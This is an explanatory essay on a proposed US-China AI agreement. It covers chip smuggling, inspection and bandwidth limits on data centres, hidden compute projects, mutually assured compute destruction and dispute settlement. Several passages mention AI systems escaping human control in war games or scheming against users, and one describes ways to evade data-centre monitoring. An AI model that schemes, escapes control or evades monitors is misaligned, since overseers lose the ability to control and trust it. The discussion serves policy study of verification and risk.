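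Smuggling makes chips harder to count. According to C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), the United States has required a licence to export the most powerful chips since 2022, and has refused licences for China by default. Smugglers have brought some into China anyway. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a working paper from a Washington think tank, cites reports by six news outlets that tens to hundreds of thousands of chips were smuggled in 2024. One smuggler reportedly handled a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 Nvidia H100s. The covert project in Plan A's scenario has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, which a few years of smuggling at the upper end of the 2024 range could supply.

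Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that chip smuggling could ruin a deal even if both sides wanted one. China might not know where all the smuggled chips were, and the United States would have no reason to believe China when it said so. He wants the United States to either enforce its export controls properly or repeal them. He thinks a deal depends more on whether Beijing can find China's chips than on whether Washington can.

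### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors could begin without any new technology by visiting every large data centre, unplugging the chips and touching them to confirm that they were cold. But this would be extremely expensive, because nobody could use those chips for anything else. Better technology would let data centres keep serving customers while showing that they weren't training new models.

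One method would limit how fast racks of chips can exchange data, because training moves far more data between them than serving customers does. Racks training a large model constantly send each other updates to the model's numbers, while racks serving customers mostly send text. Inspectors could remove the fast cables between racks and limit the remaining connection to, say, 10 megabytes a second. A rack would then need about 28 hours to send one full update for a model with a trillion numbers, stored at one byte each. A developer could try to get around the limit by compressing the updates and sending them less often. Researchers have trained fairly large models this way, but it is unclear how well this would work for the most advanced models.

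Inspectors could also record a data centre's traffic and rerun a random sample on a separate computer to check whether an approved model gives the same answers. A computer supplied by the inspectors might leak customers' data or trade secrets, but if the data centre supplies it, the inspectors can't be sure what program it is running. Cryptographic proofs could avoid this problem in principle, but they still need far too much computing power for routine use.

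Alexander thinks suitable monitoring equipment is one to two years away. Kokotajlo estimates that a crash programme would take six to 18 months and cost single-digit billions of dollars, and that the equipment would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. Existing data centres might have to stay off until the equipment was ready, so preparing early would make a deal much cheaper. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* lists faster work on verification among measures that would cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if AI never automates AI research.

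Harack (2025) also argues in *Verification for International AI Governance* that early research would reduce the cost of a later agreement and the security worries it raises. He expects severe political obstacles to regulating AI inside mobile devices, particularly weapons. Governments might therefore agree to inspect the data centre that trained a military AI but not the drones that used it.

Waiting could also make verification harder. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that its authors believe would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today. They expect the treaty to become less effective as AI advances, and they see no political will for it yet.

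### A hidden project

No count of chips would be complete, so Plan A considers what a government could do with the ones it hid. In its example, the Chinese Communist Party builds a secret data centre under a hydroelectric power station and fills it with smuggled chips. Plan A estimates that even a well-run secret project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the deal. It gives such a project around a 10% chance of building AI at the level of top human experts before 2040 while remaining undetected.

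If a secret project reached the same level in 2039, it would be several years behind the public projects. But the public projects would have paused at that level, and the secret one could keep going.

Open research would help a secret project, but the project couldn't copy progress that came from extra compute. It would also struggle to use the best public AI systems for its own research, because monitors would be watching for that. Kokotajlo adds that governments could adjust the pace of the public projects to stay ahead of any secret one. Speeding up the public projects wouldn't be enough by itself, because the secret project would copy much of their progress.

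Some people think a small hidden project would be far more dangerous than this. Kokotajlo answers that anyone who believes 100,000 hidden chips could produce superintelligence in two years should expect today's leading companies, with far more chips, to do it in a few months. This is a good argument for preferring Plan A to an unrestricted race, but it doesn't help choose between Plan A and a deal that kept algorithms secret, since a hidden project would learn less if algorithms were secret.

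Governments that fear AI might still be tempted to cheat on an agreement. One participant in the AI Futures Project's online discussion argued that if both governments thought AI was very dangerous, they would agree on a lower limit, but each could still gain an advantage by secretly going a little beyond it. Another replied that countries sometimes keep their word even when they would gain by breaking it. The first accepted this but called it a separate reason for optimism, because whether governments respect the limit depends on honour and openness rather than fear.

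### Destroying the new data centres

The paper estimates that the deal has about a 50% chance of dissolving or weakening significantly by 2040, much higher than its chance of losing to a secret project. A steady risk of about 7% a year would add up to about a 50% chance over ten years.

An AI agreement could collapse because of a dispute over something else. START and its successor, New START, limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades. Russia suspended New START in 2023 amid tensions over Ukraine, and the treaty expired in 2026. A war over Taiwan could similarly end an AI agreement, even if every inspection had gone well.

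Plan A would use mutually assured compute destruction to guard against a faster race if the deal broke down. Each country would be able to destroy the data centres the other had built since the deal began, which would return both to roughly the compute they started with. The name comes from mutually assured destruction, the nuclear doctrine that neither side will attack first because the other could still destroy it in return. The plan resembles proposals for superpowers to sabotage each other's AI projects, but both countries would agree in advance to make themselves vulnerable.

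Kokotajlo describes two ways to do this and would use both. New chips could require regular codes from the rival country, so American chips would stop working if China stopped sending codes, and vice versa. The countries could also build their new data centres near each other's borders, such as American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that each could seize the other's sites if the deal collapsed. Kokotajlo expects the staff would wreck the chips before the troops arrived, which would serve the same purpose. China wouldn't have to fire missiles at data centres outside Washington, an attack that could easily start a world war.

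Neither method is easy to trust. According to *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, no single technique gives enough protection against tampering between a chip's design and its manufacture, so a government would struggle to be sure that a rival's kill switch worked, or that its own chips didn't contain a second, hidden one. Placing data centres abroad is simpler, but the United States would have to put some of its most valuable computers within reach of the Chinese army.

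The critic who objected to surveillance in the AI Futures Project scenario thinks the nuclear comparison fails because an intelligence explosion would give no clear warning. Radar stations in Siberia, Greenland and Canada can detect a missile attack, and each side knows that the other would see one. No equivalent system exists for an intelligence explosion, so governments would have to rely on experts who often disagree. A country that broke the deal could hope that other governments would argue at length instead of responding.

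The critic also fears that a government might destroy the chips for reasons unrelated to AI safety. If the Chinese economy depended less on AI than the American one, China might gain an advantage after both countries lost their chips. An unstable American president might destroy the chips on impulse, and Chinese leaders would consider that risk before signing.

Rodriguez raised the opposite worry, which Davidson shares, that nobody would dare to carry out the threat. A government that had built its economy on AI might let a rival race ahead if stopping it meant losing its own data centres. Kokotajlo replied that the losses should be large, because otherwise governments would use the threat in ordinary trade disputes. He accepts that a government might defy the threat without being stopped. For example, a new American president might decide that alignment was nearly solved and let companies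 start an intelligence explosion, while other countries hoped for the best. He thinks those countries would hold back only if they considered the danger fairly low, and that this would still be safer than the present race.

His answer is more convincing for the early years of the deal than for the later ones. As economies came to depend on AI, destroying the chips would do more economic damage. Governments would also have less time to decide. If an intelligence explosion took less than a day by 2040, as the project's figures imply, leaders would have hours to judge disputed evidence and choose whether to destroy the chips.

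Davidson's alternative would freeze compute and allow slow progress in software. Kokotajlo calls this very reasonable but still prefers Plan A, partly because extra compute would let developers use safer methods that are less efficient. For example, if AI that reasoned in readable text needed ten times as much compute as AI that didn't, companies with growing data centres could soon have enough to use it.

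### Who decides what is too dangerous

Most disagreements would never justify destroying data centres, and Plan A says little about how to settle them. In one example from the scenario, set in 2031, a Chinese company gets promising results in continual learning, which would let an AI learn on the job from small amounts of data. This could be worth a great deal of money. But safety cases depend on testing a model before release, and a model that kept learning could pick up untested abilities.

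Because the research is public, experts around the world notice it at once. Chinese regulators think it is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The American president and Xi Jinping bargain, threaten and yell at each other over the dispute until Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. In the scenario, countries would generally ban a training practice once most of them, weighted by bargaining power, considered it unsafe.

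The critic considers this deal incomplete. It has detailed arrangements for monitoring a rival and for destroying its chips, but no procedure for settling a dispute before countries resort to force. The critic asks whether the plan is to hold a "regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". International agreements usually give countries a way to settle disputes that doesn't depend entirely on who is stronger, as the World Trade Organization's rules do.

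The critic suspects that the paper leaves out a procedure because none would suit both the United States and China. Any rule that favoured one country would put the other off. If only the two voted, they could deadlock, and neither would want to give a third country the deciding vote.

Kokotajlo replied that the authors had debated how much structure to include and still thought they had chosen well, but he would welcome a better procedure. Even without one, he argued, open research and the threat of destruction would be a big improvement on today, when governments have neither. The critic answered that this might be true but still not persuade anyone to sign. A leader would be trading a vague danger from AI for the definite danger of putting the national economy at a rival's mercy, and would want to know the rules before signing.

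Kokotajlo models the relationship on the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War. The two had been enemies, and the Soviets spied on the Manhattan Project throughout, but their staffs were in constant contact about who would do what. He imagines hundreds of officials in Washington and Beijing working together in the same way, instead of signing a treaty and going home. But the wartime allies had an obvious common enemy, whereas in the continual learning dispute the two governments disagree about whether there is any danger.

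Smaller disputes might be harder to manage than dramatic ones. In a scenario imagined by a participant in the project's discussion, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a new training dataset. Academics suspect the dataset has made the company's AI smarter, but standard tests don't show it. The American regulator has 200 staff, who are also handling complaints about bias, persuasion and an ocean data centre that harms fish. By the time it has talked to its Indian counterpart, European and American companies have copied the method. Months later, new tests suggest the method may make models more likely to scheme against their users, and the president has to ask other leaders to give up something they all now use.

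An agreement could at least say whether a company must pause the disputed work while governments argue. If work stopped whenever a major power objected, the American regulator in this story would have had time to investigate. But governments could then object to a foreign company's research just to help their own companies catch up. If work continued until everyone agreed to ban it, companies would have a reason to prolong the argument. Either rule would remove some of the uncertainty that the critic thinks would stop governments from signing.

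### What Washington would give up

Kokotajlo calls giving up the American lead in algorithms a serious concession and thinks it is one reason China might accept the deal. In return, the deal would lock in an American advantage in compute. He is open to different terms, and some of his co-authors thought ordinary auditing might be enough without full openness.

In the scenario, the United States goes from having ten times as much compute as China to less than twice as much by 2040. It would therefore give up most of its lead in both compute and algorithms.

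Anthropic instead wants the United States to stay ahead by limiting China's supply of chips. It says export controls have worked very well, and that Chinese developers have come close to American ones only through talent, loopholes in the controls and copying from American models. Anthropic competes with those developers, so it benefits from the controls. But if it is right about how much they depend on loopholes and American models, the United States could do more to protect its lead before it had to give that lead up in negotiations.

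Kokotajlo offers American officials reasons to accept the deal even if they doubt that AI will escape control. Many of them want to beat China because the United States is a democracy, and he argues that a race could end American democracy by giving a president or a chief executive an army of superintelligent systems. A race could also lead to war if other countries thought they were about to lose all their power.

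Rodriguez asked him how this compared with the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union both supported. He said that in both cases the leading power holds back to get a deal. He thinks the reasons for restraint are stronger with AI, because nuclear weapons are very unlikely to turn on their owner and are little use in a domestic power struggle. But the non-proliferation treaty was easier for the leading powers to accept in one respect, because it tries to stop other countries from catching up, while Plan A would help them do so.

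He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match its rules. That would give China more reason to take the offer seriously and make Americans safer during the negotiations. For example, the government could require companies to use 80% of their compute for customers and 20% for research and training, instead of perhaps half for each. He guesses that this would slow progress by 25% to 50%. In Gan's model, cutting the research share from 50% to 20% would lengthen the takeoff period from 18 months to about 23.5, which is close to the low end of his guess.

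### Why Beijing might refuse

Kokotajlo said in July 2026 that China's leaders probably didn't take loss of control very seriously and believed that time was on their side. He didn't expect them to want a deal while they held both views. He thought they might change their minds after more incidents like the Hugging Face attack, or once they realised that the American advantage in compute would keep them behind when superintelligence arrived.

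The critic doubts that China's leaders will come to see themselves as losing. China leads the United States in electricity, batteries, drones, industrial robots and many other technologies, and its leaders may expect to catch up in AI too. They might also doubt that being a few months behind would be disastrous. A confident country would have to change its mind very quickly to accept intrusive inspections.

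Kokotajlo conceded that the argument for Chinese participation would be much weaker if China caught up or didn't see the danger of a short lag. He added that the United States would then have more reason to want a deal, since the country falling behind usually does. But both governments have to want a deal at the same time. It is probably easiest to reach when neither is confident of winning, or when both fear AI more than they fear each other.

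Friedman argues that even if Chinese leaders fully accepted the risks, they might prefer weaker AI under their own control to better AI from a consortium that could inspect their research and limit their military. The Communist Party sees technological self-reliance as essential to its own security, and AI as a means of strengthening the state. A government with that preference would value slower American progress less than Plan A assumes.

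### What other countries would get

Alexander describes other countries as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". They would follow the rules in return for access to AI, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth. He says the deal could work without them, because no other country can do much with AI on its own. Kokotajlo thinks they would have to join within a year or two, since several are essential to the chip supply chain and others would be catching up.

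Other countries would have a strong reason to join. If the United States won a race to superintelligence, its companies could take over their industries and its armed forces could easily defeat theirs. Some would also gain bargaining power. Mongolia has almost no AI industry, but as a host of American data centres it could ask for part-ownership and the right to see what happened inside them, and it could threaten to seize them. When Rodriguez suggested that Canadians might protest against hosting Chinese data centres, Kokotajlo said another country could host them instead.

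How much say these countries would have is much less clear. The critic expects China to resist any arrangement in which a group of democracies could outvote it. In the scenario, foreigners also receive smaller payments than Americans. Kokotajlo says he is predicting what the United States would agree to, and that he would like the payments to become equal in the long run.

### What the two governments have said

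Neither government's public position was close to Plan A in late 2026. The one-year trade truce that Trump and Xi agreed to in October 2025 left American controls on AI chips untouched, according to *Drawing The Geopolitical Boundaries Around AI* (Sehgal and Harrison, 2025). Trump's remark that whoever wins superintelligence wins is also hard to reconcile with helping China catch up.

Chinese official language about AI risk has become stronger. On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system. That month, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human control and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The essay doesn't commit the government to anything, but it is evidence against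 Kokotajlo's judgement in July that the leadership wasn't taking the danger seriously.

Kokotajlo puts little weight on what governments say they would never do. He points out that the Trump administration went from opposing almost all AI regulation to forcing a company to withdraw its best model. His group has also run about 100 war games in which players act as governments, companies and AI systems. In these games, the United States and China quite often agree to shut down their data centres together, but usually after an AI has already escaped. About ten of the games started with both countries already interested in something like Plan A. Those games went much better on average, though some still ended badly. In one, the two governments limited compute without opening up the research, made little progress on alignment, and lost control of AI after a new American administration removed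 the limits.
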